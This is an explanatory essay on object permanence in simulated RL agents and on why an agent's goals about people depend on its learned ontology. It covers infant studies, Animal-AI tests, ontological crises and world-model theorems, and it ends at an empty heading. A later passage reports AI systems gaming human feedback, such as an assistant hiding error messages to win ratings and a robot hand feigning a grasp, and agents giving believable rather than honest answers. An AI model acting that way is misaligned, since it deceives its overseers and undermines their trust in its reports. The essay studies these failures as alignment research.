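# Intuitive physics and object concepts in agents trained in simulation

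## What an object concept is, and how to test for one without words

Intuitive physics is the set of everyday expectations, held without equations, about how objects move, collide, support and block one another. The best known is object permanence, which means representing an object as still existing while one cannot perceive it. Psychologists have studied object permanence in infants for about a century, and have also tested apes, parrots and chicks. More recently, AI researchers have used their methods to test artificial systems, including agents that learn by trial and error in a simulated world without any language. Whether such an agent comes to represent lasting objects matters for AI safety because human values are largely about people and things, and it is unclear what it would mean for an agent to have a goal about them if its learned model contains neither.

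In one simple test, an agent stands in a fenced arena facing a blue wall and cannot move for the first few moments. A green sphere, which gives a reward on contact, drops behind the wall and out of view. The agent can then move, and must get round the wall to the sphere before time runs out. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) uses this trial to introduce its virtual laboratory, which recreates animal experiments for machines. An agent that succeeds may have kept track of the sphere, but it may also have picked up a habit of looking behind walls, or wandered about until it bumped into something green, and one success does not show which.

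### How the agent learns

A reinforcement learning agent learns which actions to take from a reward signal. At every time step the simulator supplies an observation, the agent returns an action, and the simulator computes what happens next. In Animal-AI the observation is usually a first-person camera image, and there are nine actions: doing nothing, moving forwards or backwards, turning six degrees left or right, and the combinations of moving and turning. The reward starts at zero and falls by 1/*T* at each step of an episode that lasts at most *T* steps. Touching a green sphere raises it by an amount that depends on the sphere's size. An agent that ends the episode by touching a sphere worth *r* after *k* steps finishes with *r* − *k*/*T*, and training adjusts the agent's parameters to increase such totals. The reward signal does not describe spheres or walls, or indicate that they continue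 to exist.

The simulator keeps a complete list of the objects in the arena, including those behind walls, with their positions, velocities and contacts. The agent never receives this list, but experimenters can give it some of the same information by replacing the camera image with "raycasts", simulated rays that fan out from the agent and return what kind of object each one hits and how far away it is. Because raycasts already divide the world into kinds of object, the success of an agent trained on them is weaker evidence that it has learned concepts for itself.

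Once the sphere has dropped, the camera image shows a blue wall and nothing else of use. An agent that reacted only to the current image would do the same thing whether or not a sphere had ever fallen. Any difference has to come through the latent state, the internal numbers in which a system summarises what it has observed so far. Write $o_t$ for the observation at step $t$ and $a_t$ for the action. The latent state is then

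$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

and the agent chooses $a_t$ on the basis of $h_t$. Training shapes both the function $f$ and the rule for choosing, which researchers call the policy.

Some agents also have a world model, a part that predicts how the surroundings will change, often given the agent's actions. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared a learning algorithm that has a world model, Dreamer-v3, with one that doesn't, Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). PPO adjusts the policy directly, so that actions that lead to reward become more probable. Dreamer-v3 learns to compress its observations, predict rewards and future states, and estimate the value of each state, and it uses all of this to learn how to act. A world model is a more obvious place for an agent to represent a hidden object, because predicting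 the view from the far side of the wall is easier if the latent state still contains the sphere. However, having a world model doesn't guarantee that the agent will represent the object.

Unlike agents, systems trained only to predict video take no actions and pursue no reward, but they do not automatically learn object permanence either. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes video generators whose objects vanish behind occluders and re-emerge in impossible places.

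### What the terms cover

Object permanence can mean representing only that a hidden object still exists, or also representing its properties and how it would behave. According to Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object individuation in young infants*, hidden-object tests examine whether infants realise that the object still exists, keeps its features and location, and obeys the same regularities as visible things. An agent might represent that something is behind the blue wall but no longer represent that it is green, or that it would roll if pushed.

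*Early knowledge of object motion* (Spelke, Katz and colleagues, 1994) defines continuity as movement along a connected, unobstructed path, so that nothing jumps from one place to another. It treats smoothness of motion separately, but *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2018) at one point describes continuity as following a smooth trajectory. Solidity is the principle that one solid object cannot pass through the space another occupies.

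Causality is the relation in which one event brings about another, so changing the first makes a difference to the second. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024), a review of infant research, describes a test of it. Eleven-month-old infants watched a medium-sized cylinder roll down a ramp and knock a toy bug halfway along a track. They then looked longer when a small cylinder knocked the bug to the end than when a large one did. When the medium cylinder had instead knocked the bug to the end, this difference disappeared, since either result was then possible.

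A thing has agenthood if it pursues goals rather than only being moved. Researchers also call any reinforcement learning system an "agent", but whether such a system represents *other* things as agents is a separate question.

### Searching and looking

The older of the two wordless methods is search. In *The Construction of Reality in the Child*, Piaget (1955) described how infants build up their world through perception and movement, and much of his evidence came from hiding things from his own children. If an adult covers an attractive toy with a cloth, an infant younger than about nine months doesn't try to lift the cloth, although infants of that age can lift cloths and grasp toys. Piaget concluded that for them the toy has ceased to exist. Slightly older infants do search, but after finding the toy at place A and then watching someone hide it at place B, they reach for A again. Johnson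 (2020), in *Object Concept*, puts the successful replications of this "A-not-B error" in the hundreds. For Piaget, the concept is complete only when a child can follow a toy through moves made out of sight, checking each place where it might have ended up.

Researchers still disagree about what the error reveals. Johnson reports that Adele Diamond traced it to weak short-term memory and difficulty in suppressing a practised reach, while Linda Smith and colleagues got infants to make the error with no toy hidden. To search, an infant must also be able to perform one action (lifting the cloth) in order to perform another (grasping the toy). This skill has nothing to do with permanence, and infants acquire it at about the age when they begin to search. So a failed search is weak evidence that an infant, or a simulated agent that steers badly, lacks the concept.

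*Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) describes a test that requires no reaching. The method, now known as violation of expectation, compares responses to an impossible event and a matched possible one, measured here by how long the infant looks. Twenty-one infants, on average five months and twelve days old, watched a wooden screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge until their interest had dropped by half. An experimenter then placed a yellow box behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back down. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees as though the box were gone, then returned to reveal the box in its original place. The experimenters created this illusion with a one-way mirror and a second, identical stage.

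Infants generally look longer at what is new, and after the full swings, the shorter movement in the possible event was the new one. An infant who had lost track of the box should therefore have preferred the possible event. Instead, the infants looked longer at the impossible event on all three pairs of trials (p = 0.0004). Another 22 infants saw the same two movements with the box off to one side, out of the way, and showed no overall preference. Margoni and colleagues note that the effect also appeared at four and a half months, and at three and a half months among infants who habituated quickly.

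Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, offered a duller explanation. Infants who have not finished taking in a display sometimes prefer to see the familiar version again. The three psychologists wrote looking time as a sum: a general level *L*, an effect *CS* of a change in the screen's movement since habituation, an effect *CB* of a change in whether a box is there, and an effect *P* of impossibility. Each effect enters with a plus sign where the change or the impossibility occurs and with a minus sign where it does not. For infants habituated to the full swing without a box, this gives

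- impossible event: *L* − *CS* + *CB* + *P*
- possible event: *L* + *CS* + *CB* − *P*

The difference is 2(*P* − *CS*). The 1985 result could come from a positive *P*, meaning that infants were surprised by the impossible event, or from a *P* of zero and a negative *CS*, meaning that they simply preferred the familiar swing. Bogartz and colleagues then habituated each of 36 infants to one of three events and tested every infant on those three and a fourth. They found that familiarity and novelty explained the looking times and impossibility did not.

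The 1985 control counts somewhat against this. With the box out of the way, *P* cancels out of the comparison, and a preference for the familiar swing should still have appeared. It appeared only among infants who saw the full swing first, and only on the first pair of trials. That looks too weak to explain the main result, though it does not explain away the later data. The method as a whole remains contested. Paulus (2022) argues that infant psychology should abandon it. Margoni and colleagues defend it, but accept that researchers must rule out explanations like Bogartz's each time they use it.

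Tests of machines can replace looking time with a surprise score, which measures how far events depart from a model's predictions. Benchmarks such as IntPhys rely on this score. As with looking time, a higher score may reflect an unusual image rather than an impossible event. Piloto and colleagues therefore added training videos that end the same way as the impossible ones but are physically possible, such as one in which a plank falls flat on a floor where no object ever stood.

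Psychologists also disagree about where infants get these expectations. The core knowledge hypothesis holds that infants and some animals start out with basic expectations about objects, agents, number and space. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, counts six such systems, functional at birth and shared with many other species, and cites newly hatched chicks among her evidence. The rival view is that infants learn how objects behave over their first months. Johnson points out that newborns respond only to the visible parts of a half-hidden rod, and that four-month-olds treat a moving object as persisting when it disappears for less than a tenth of a second but not for more than six tenths. After a few trials in which they see the object's whole path, four-month-olds predict its movement with their eyes about as well as six-month-olds do, although the benefit fades within half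 an hour. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024) add that Spelke's theory leaves the development of core knowledge unexplained. Experience alone does not explain all the findings either, because infant monkeys improve at such tasks much faster than human infants do, which Johnson takes as a sign of brain maturation. A simulated agent that starts from random parameters has no core knowledge unless its designers build some in, so any object concept it has must come from its training and its architecture. If it has no object concept, that shows only that this particular training was not enough.

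### Shortcuts and control tasks

Like a long look, a successful search does not prove that an agent has an object concept. In one of the 2024 tests, adapted from work with primates, a sphere drops into one of three walled enclosures, and the agent has to choose which ramp to climb. It cannot climb back out, so it cannot correct a wrong choice. An agent could pass by going to where it last saw the sphere and searching from there. This requires remembering a place but not expecting the sphere to still exist, and the agent would go to the same spot even if the sphere had burst on landing. Bogartz and colleagues cite a similar suggestion about infants, made by Meltzoff and Moore in 1998, that looking-time results may show a representation of past events rather than object permanence.

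To rule out this shortcut, Voudouris and colleagues pair the enclosures with a task modelled on an experiment with chicks. A sphere starts rolling from the centre of the arena towards one side. In some trials the lights go out while it is still equally far from both sides, and when they come back on it is behind a wall. The agent can't find the sphere by going to where it last saw it. It has to infer the location from the direction of the roll, or from the fact that only one wall is big enough to hide a sphere. An agent could also solve this task by going behind the largest wall, but that strategy doesn't help with three enclosures whose walls are all equally wide. The agent is also frozen while the sphere moves, because otherwise it could set off towards a visible sphere and keep going. Baillargeon and colleagues raised a similar objection to earlier studies of infants reaching for objects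 in the dark.

Each of these tests comes with control tasks, which keep the test's layout and demands but remove the need for the ability being tested, here by making the walls transparent or taking them away. If an agent fails with both transparent and opaque walls, it may be bad at climbing ramps, so its failure on the hidden version is not evidence about whether it has object permanence. If it passes with transparent walls and fails with opaque ones, it fails because the goal is hidden. If it passes both, it may still have done so without an object concept. To measure how well an agent can do without one, Voudouris and colleagues use a hand-coded agent that approaches any goal in view, avoids red danger zones, steers around walls and remembers nothing. Its score on hidden trials can be reached without object permanence, so a learning agent has to beat that score to provide evidence of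 permanence.

### Behaviour, internal state and goals

People who say that an agent "has object permanence" may mean that it behaves as if the sphere persists, that its latent state represents the sphere and its location while the wall hides it, or that its goals refer to the sphere itself.

Either claim can be true without the other. An agent that always goes behind the largest wall behaves, on many trials, as if the sphere persists, but its latent state need not represent a sphere. Conversely, on the 1985 interpretation, five-month-olds represent the hidden box but still would not search for a hidden toy. Similarly, a probe, which is a small model trained to predict a chosen fact from another model's internal activity, might recover the sphere's position from the latent state of an agent whose policy doesn't use that information.

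An agent's goals are harder to test for. Piaget thought that young infants treat an object as an extension of their own action, something they can bring back by repeating the action. A simulated agent could be like that permanently. Its latent state might accurately record which sequence of turns and steps will fill the camera image with green, and that would be enough to pass every test described above. During training, the sphere, the green image and the reward occur together, so the reward does not favor pursuing one of them over the others. Only a situation that separates them, such as one with a sign painted the same green, could begin to show which one the agent pursues. The difference hardly matters for a sphere, but it would matter a good deal if the agent's task were to keep a person safe, because a person continues to exist, and can come to harm, while out of the camera's view.

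## Why goals about people and things need those entities in the agent's model

An agent can steer towards an outcome only if its internal state varies with that outcome. In an agent that learns a model of its surroundings, this variation depends on the learned ontology, which is the set of entities and properties that the model distinguishes. If the model does not distinguish a safe person from a hurt one, the agent cannot prefer one to the other, however carefully someone writes its goal. The proof takes two lines, but it is easy to read too much into the result.

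### Two worlds, one latent state

Suppose a robot watches a room through a camera, without sound. A woman walks behind a wall. In one world, *S*, she sits down and reads. In another, *H*, a shelf falls on her and she lies injured. The camera shows the same wall in both worlds.

Write $f$ for the agent's whole encoder, which turns a world, by way of all the observations it has produced so far, into a latent state. Write $u$ for a utility function, a rule that gives each latent state a number, higher for states the agent prefers. The agent then values a world $w$ at $u(f(w))$. The observations are the same in both worlds, so $f(S) = f(H)$, and therefore

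$$u(f(S)) = u(f(H)).$$

No choice of $u$ avoids this, because $u$ receives only the latent state. It can match a human ranking of worlds only if that ranking gives equal value to all worlds that $f$ maps to the same latent state. If the woman's safety is worth 1 and her injury 0, any single value for both worlds is off by at least 0.5 in one of them.

This argument seems to prove too much, because a human guard at the same monitor could not tell the worlds apart either, yet guards care about people behind walls. A utility function can apply to the situations that the agent's model treats as possible, rather than to the latent state as a whole, with the latent state supplying their probabilities. Suppose the model still contains the woman and gives her a 0.9 chance of being safe and a 0.1 chance of being injured. Let safety have a utility of 1, an untreated injury 0 and a treated injury 0.8,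 and let walking round the wall reduce utility by 0.02. Staying put has an expected utility of 0.9, and checking on her has an expected utility of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.96. The agent therefore checks on her, even though its latent state is the same in *S* and *H*.

Without object permanence, the agent's latent state records only a wall and an empty floor once the woman is out of view. This also merges *S* and *H* with a third world where nobody came in. No situation in the model has a woman behind the wall, so checking would only lower the agent's utility by 0.02, and it stays where it is. Raising the value of her safety from 1 to 1,000 makes no difference. If she later limps into view, the images in the two worlds differ and the utility function can rank them, but by then the agent has missed its chance to help. The agent could also have kept the bad image from appearing by locking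 her in.

The argument does not require a separate variable for "woman", because a model that tracked every atom in the room would distinguish *S* from *H* without grouping any atoms into people. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) describes a view on which utility is a function of complete physical descriptions of the world, so the function has to pick out things like beauty or consciousness from the particles. On that view, the concept of a person could be in the goal instead of the model. But it has to be in one of them, and an agent with a camera and a limited latent state does not track atoms. Demski rejects the view and attaches preferences to events the agent can think of, treating tables and chairs the same way as quarks. The preferences then depend directly on the agent's concepts. A reviewer of the essay objects that it doesn't specify what language these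 events are expressed in or how their desirability changes with evidence.

A model can merge some states without harm. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which two states carry different rewards but produce identical observations whatever the agent does, so no amount of experience reveals the best action. Kosoy compares this to valuing a Flying Spaghetti Monster in a world that behaves the same with or without it. Her remedy is to attach rewards to "instrumental states", which count as different only if some course of action would lead to different observations. By this standard *S* and *H* are different, since a robot that went round the wall would see different things, so a model that merges them loses information the agent could obtain. Kosoy proves that for any reward of this kind there is an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate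 of it, though the experiment may do damage. In one of her examples, an agent makes paperclips inside a shuttered box, and opening the shutter to look at them sets off the machinery and ruins them.

### When the model is replaced

Designers might try to avoid the problem by giving the agent a model that contains people from the start and writing its goal in those terms, but the goal can stop making sense when the agent finds a better model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model with no atoms in it, its goal no longer refers to anything. He calls this an ontological crisis and proposes a procedure for translating the old goal into the terms of the new model.

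1. Each model is a finite set of hidden states. For every action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model $O_0$ and the new model $O_1$ share the same actions and sensors.
2. The agent looks for a translation $\phi$ that turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. It also looks for one in the other direction, which de Blanc writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse.
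3. Each model should be able to simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old model, taking an action there and translating back should give roughly what the new model predicts, so $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$ should be close to $T_1^x$, and $\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}$ close to $T_0^x$. Sensor predictions should survive too, so $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$ and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ close to $A_0$.
4. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, gives the size of each mismatch. A hill-climbing search adjusts both translations to make the total small.
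5. The agent values a new state at the average utility of the old states it translates into: $U_1(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_0(s')$.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs of the search mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It mapped the new middle square to the old second with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. So the right end kept its utility of 1 and every other square got 0, which agrees with common sense.

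The example is easy because the agent's sensors can identify the goal. If the goal had been the old second square, the same translation would have given the new middle square a utility of about a half. Whether standing there is half a success depends on what whoever set the goal wanted, which cannot be determined from the structure of the two models. Translation also cannot restore a distinction that the new model lacks. If the old model separates *S* from *H* and the new one has only a state for "wall, nobody in view", $\phi$ might turn that state into 90 per cent *S* and 10 per cent *H*. The agent would then value it at 0.9 whatever had happened to the woman. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large models.

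One reply in forum discussion of the paper is that many idealised agents never face such a crisis. If an agent's utility function and its prior (the hypotheses it starts with and their probabilities) share one ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology, because evidence only moves probability among hypotheses it already has. If none of those hypotheses fits, the agent becomes increasingly confused. If they are rich enough, it models the new evidence in terms of its original ontology. Its utility function still applies in both cases.

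The reply is correct, but the goal can still go wrong. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, shows how with an imaginary agent that has unlimited computing power and the goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. A carbon atom counts as diamond if it is covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. One version of the agent considers only universes made of classical atoms, as physicists might have described them before the discovery of the nucleus, so a simple function can count the diamond in any future the agent imagines.

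In the real universe, this agent soon gathers evidence of nuclear and quantum physics. It cannot conclude that a carbon atom is made of electrons and a nucleus with six protons, because it has no such hypothesis. The simplest explanation left to it is that an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imagined universe outside that computer. Its goal still has a precise meaning, but no longer concerns the diamonds its makers had in mind.

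### Finding the entity in someone else's model

People can read a fixed ontology of atoms, but a trained agent's latent state is a long list of numbers that nobody designed. Arbital distinguishes two reasons why designers might be unable to specify diamond. They might not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they might know exactly and still be unable to find diamonds in the agent's model.

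The article's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that predicts its observations from a webcam using any program below a certain length and running time. The best program might contain an atom-by-atom simulation of the world, but no general rule can determine how many diamonds an arbitrary program represents. Only the program's outputs, the predicted webcam bits, have a known meaning.

Even in a readable model, the concept may become ambiguous. Once the diamond agent knows about neutrons, something has to determine whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. The concept of a person raises the same problem. If someone values whole human minds and then learns that minds consist of brain regions and abilities, they have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees, which have some of those parts but not others. Redefining "person" in terms of the parts settles that moral question, even if no one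 noticed it was a moral one. According to Arbital, designers will probably meet such problems long before an agent discovers new physics, because an agent may find a more efficient way to represent what it already knows.

A commenter on the article argues that the problem arises only because the definition of a diamond is written by hand. In the commenter's view, the process that taught an agent what a programmer is could teach it again under a new physical theory, but more likely the agent's beliefs about what "programmer" refers to would adjust along with its beliefs about physics. This seems right about physics, since people learned that they are made of atoms without losing track of one another. But the objection assumes that the agent has acquired the concept, which is in doubt for an agent trained on camera images and a reward signal. The commenter also accepts that getting agents to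 care about things in the real world is a problem.

An AI that is supposed to serve a person has to relate its own model to the person's. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that human values are about hidden variables in human models, not about observations. The eyes receive light, and the brain infers from it that there is a tree or that someone is happy. People also want these variables to be good in fact, not just in their own estimation. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. In a later note on the essay, Wentworth imagines paying to have names etched on a plaque and launched out of the solar system. The customer cares whether the names are really there, although nothing the customer could do after the launch would show it. Kosoy's instrumental states look too coarse for human values here, since they merge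 the outcome where the names are on the plaque with the one where they aren't, and the customer prefers the first.

But a hidden variable is part of a model, and the model may be wrong. For example, a person can value the happiness of ghosts, even though there may be no ghosts for an AI to make happy. Wentworth's pointers problem is to work out which variables in the environment, or in another model, correspond to the hidden variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't solve it. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds, some of which contain a genocide in an obscure country. The person usually doesn't notice the genocide, and gives low ratings only to worlds where mass graves appear in the news. The AI may conclude that people want genocides to be hidden.

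An AI that adopts the human model may predict badly, but a better model may not contain the variables that the person values. In a review of Wentworth's essay, Kosoy sketches a possible solution. The agent starts from a deliberately incomplete high-level model where the reward makes sense, and considers only hypotheses that come with a map back to that model. The reward of a detailed state is the reward of the high-level state it maps to. This resembles de Blanc's translation, except that every hypothesis already includes its translation. However, the high-level model can never change, so if it has no people in it, no later discovery will add them to the goal.

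There is some reason to expect other minds to share concepts such as "tree". Trees share a pattern that helps anyone predict things, so Wentworth thinks an alien would notice it too. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, one model's hidden variable must be a function of another's.

### Goals about images, or about approval

A goal can instead be defined over percepts, the agent's own observations, which never change with the model, so no crisis can arise. De Blanc notes that AIXI, the theoretical agent on which AIXI-tl is based, works this way because it maximises the values that arrive in its reward channel. He finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, and any signal is only a proxy for them. An agent whose goal is to receive images of diamonds can put pictures of diamonds in front of its webcam. In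 the room with the wall, an agent whose goal is to avoid images of injured people has no reason to act while the woman lies out of view.

Human approval looks more promising, because the supervisor does have the concept of a person. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, express a human's values as a weighted sum of features. For a complete course of events $\xi$,

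$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega} \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega,$$

where $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how far feature $\omega$ is really present and $R_\omega$ is how much the human likes it. They call $\lambda$ the human's ontology. A supervisor who sees only part of what happens has to replace $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ with a belief about it. In an early experiment that they cite, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp, and the evaluators rewarded it.

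The merged-worlds argument also applies when the supervisor's observations take the place of the encoder. If the supervisor watches through the same camera as the robot, *S* and *H* look identical and get the same approval, so training favours whatever looks good. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of a software assistant that gets better ratings by hiding the error messages from a failed installation than by leaving them visible. They prove that, when the state fully determines what the supervisor observes, a policy that maximises such feedback but is not truly the best one makes its results look better than they are, sacrifices real value to make a good impression, or does both. Designers could correct for this if they knew exactly what supervisors believe on seeing each observation. The correction would sometimes recover the true values up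 to a constant, but in other cases it would leave an ambiguity that more feedback of the same kind cannot remove.

However, approval can give a robot information that images alone cannot, because the supervisor knows that the woman still exists behind the wall and may reward the robot for going to check on her. The robot could learn from this to represent her, or it could just learn to walk round a wall whenever a moving figure disappears behind it. That habit would work until she disappeared in some other way, such as behind a closing door.

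An agent may not learn to answer honestly even if every judgement during training is correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent trained to answer questions about things its developers cannot observe. The developers want honest answers, but an agent that gives the answer its evaluator would believe does equally well as long as the evaluator makes no mistakes. If the evaluator would be wrong in some situation outside training, a training method that does not favour one equally capable agent over another may produce either the honest agent or the one that gives believable answers.

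### Absent, unlocated or unpursued

If the robot leaves the woman lying behind the wall, its model may lack the concept it needed. In that case, the robot needs different training or a different architecture, because rewriting the goal or searching the latent state will not help.

The reward can be part of that training, so an agent's goal can help shape its model rather than being added afterward. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes that an agent's description and evaluation of the world arise together from its goal. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that human values lie partly in how people divide up the possibilities, so that someone who has given up a religious diet may still begin planning dinner by asking "meat or dairy?" The proof still applies because it holds for any encoder, but the reward affects which encoders training is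 likely to produce. A simulator's state includes what has happened behind the wall. If designers use that information to give a lower reward in *H* than in *S*, the agent benefits from keeping track of the woman. That incentive is much weaker if they compute the reward from the camera image.

The agent's model may instead contain the concept without anyone knowing which of the thousands of numbers in the latent state encode it. Researchers use probes to look for such concepts. The concept can still guide the agent, since training may have tied the agent's behaviour to it. But without knowing where it is, designers cannot write a goal in terms of the concept or check whether the agent's existing goal refers to it.

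Even if researchers have found the concept in the agent's model, the agent may pursue something else. This happens in goal misgeneralisation, where an agent competently pursues the wrong goal once it leaves its training conditions. Friedl and colleagues help to separate this problem from that of a missing concept, because their proofs assume that the agent and its developers share the same variables, yet the wrong behaviour remains possible. They also ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable that maps to nothing in the agent's model.

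An ordinary false belief is different from a missing concept. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a pizza drone whose map labels a highway as its destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. The drone has the concept of a destination and pursues it, so it only needs a better map.

Replacing the wall with glass, as in the Animal-AI control tasks, would narrow down why the robot fails to help the woman. If it helps her when it can see her but not when the wall hides her, it can recognise an injury and act on it. The likely fault is then that its model stops representing her when she goes out of view, though it may instead consider an accident improbable. If it also ignores her through the glass, its inaction won't show whether it can't tell injured people from healthy ones or can but pursues something else.

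## Whether learning to act forces an agent to represent objects

If a robot leaves an injured woman behind a wall, its model of the world may not represent people, because nothing in its training required it to. Researchers have long disputed whether skilled action requires a model at all. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from perceiving and reacting without internal representations. Recent theorems contradict this for agents that can pursue many different goals. They establish less about objects, because a model can predict the world correctly without dividing it into separate objects.

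### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, and that the agent sees the current state in full, has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. On every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

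In the proof, an experimenter extracts the model by offering the agent bets. Suppose nudging a ball sends it behind a wall with a probability $p$ that the experimenter doesn't know.

1. The experimenter sets an either-or goal: nudge the ball ten times from the same spot, and have it go behind the wall either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times.
2. The agent's first action commits it to one of these alternatives.
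3. The experimenter repeats this for every $r$ from 0 to 10. A perfect agent bets on "more than $r$" while that is likelier, then switches.
4. The switch marks the median number of successes. If $p$ is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes is 0.35 and the chance of at most seven is 0.62. The agent therefore switches at seven, and the experimenter estimates $p$ as 7/10.

For any action $a$ that leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability $P$, the error of the estimate is at most

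$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

Longer goals therefore make it possible to determine the agent's model from its choices, even if the agent often fails at them. This does not apply to an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes, because it can be optimal without its choices giving any information about the probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, although the agent failed completely at some goals.

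The bound allows a model to miss rare events. For an agent with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the model's estimate of a probability of 0.7 is within 0.07 of the true value. But if a shelf falls on the woman with a probability of 0.001, the permitted error is 0.0047, which is larger than the probability itself, so the bound allows a model in which shelves never fall.

The method recovers a table that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Suppose an arena contains two balls, each in its own row of ten positions, which makes 100 states. The table could number those states in any order and still be a perfect model, though no entry would stand for a ball. An object-centric representation, with a separate slot for each ball, would make the same predictions, and the theorem gives no reason to expect this representation rather than the table. Richens and colleagues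 also point out that they have shown only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. Even a perfect table can leave causes undetermined. If a state consists of two variables and the first causes the second at the same moment, almost any such table is equally compatible with the second causing the first.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) recovers causal structure by placing stronger requirements on the agent. The agent makes a single decision that does not affect the rest of the environment, as when a doctor assesses a patient's risk. It must decide well after any "local intervention", which is a change to one variable that does not depend on the others, such as shifting an object by a fixed distance. It must also decide well after any random mixture of such changes. The agent knows which change has occurred but cannot retrain.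 The best decision must also depend on how the environment behaves, or there would be nothing to learn. For almost all environments of this kind, an optimal agent's decisions determine the causal graph of everything that influences its utility, along with the probabilities. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may lack some weak causal links.

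This proof also looks for the point where a decision switches. Suppose a robot gains 1 by looking behind a wall if a ball is there and loses 1 if it is not. Shoving a block knocks the ball behind the wall with probability $p$. The experimenter announces a lottery: with probability $q$ someone shoves the block, and otherwise someone puts the ball elsewhere. Before it sees the outcome, looking is worth

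$$q(2p-1) - (1-q) = 2pq - 1$$

to the robot. If it starts to look once $q$ passes 0.625, $p$ must be 0.8.

Whoever set up the problem chose the separate variables for the block and the ball, which make this causal graph seem closer to a model with objects in it, and required the agent to cope with changes to them. If they had described the same world as thousands of particles and required the agent to cope with changes to each one, the theorem would have produced a graph of particles. The theorem also covers only variables that influence the utility, so the agent need not learn about anything else. It does not cover most reinforcement learning, because the agent's actions change the world, though Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended.

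### When part of the world is out of sight

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees everything, so it doesn't cover cases such as a sphere hidden behind a wall. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that some tasks with hidden states require memory. Suppose two histories end with the same image of a wall, but a green sphere fell behind the wall in only one of them. The agent has to bet on whether it would see green if it walked around the wall. The chance of seeing green is 0.9 after the history with the sphere and 0.1 after the other.

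An agent with the same latent state after both histories must bet the same way in both, so on average it wins half the time, while the best agent wins 90 per cent of the time. Its regret, or proportional shortfall, is 1 − 0.5/0.9 = 0.44. More generally, suppose the right bets are opposite and each probability is at least $\gamma$ away from one half. If the agent merges the two histories in a fraction $q$ of the cases it faces, its average regret is at least

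$$q \cdot \frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

An agent with low regret must therefore distinguish between most such histories. This still falls short of object permanence, because one remembered bit, "walk round" or "don't", would be enough for this bet. The agent would need to make further distinctions to bet well on where the sphere is, what colour it is and whether it would roll. But Nayebi says that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to distinguish states that its goals never test.

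*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that see only part of the world and act partly at random. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent has to know the hidden probabilities to choose the more likely alternative. It can then move at random until it succeeds, perhaps without ever knowing that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, such an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking time, which Animal-AI has, might make the theorem false.

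### Whether different learners find the same concepts

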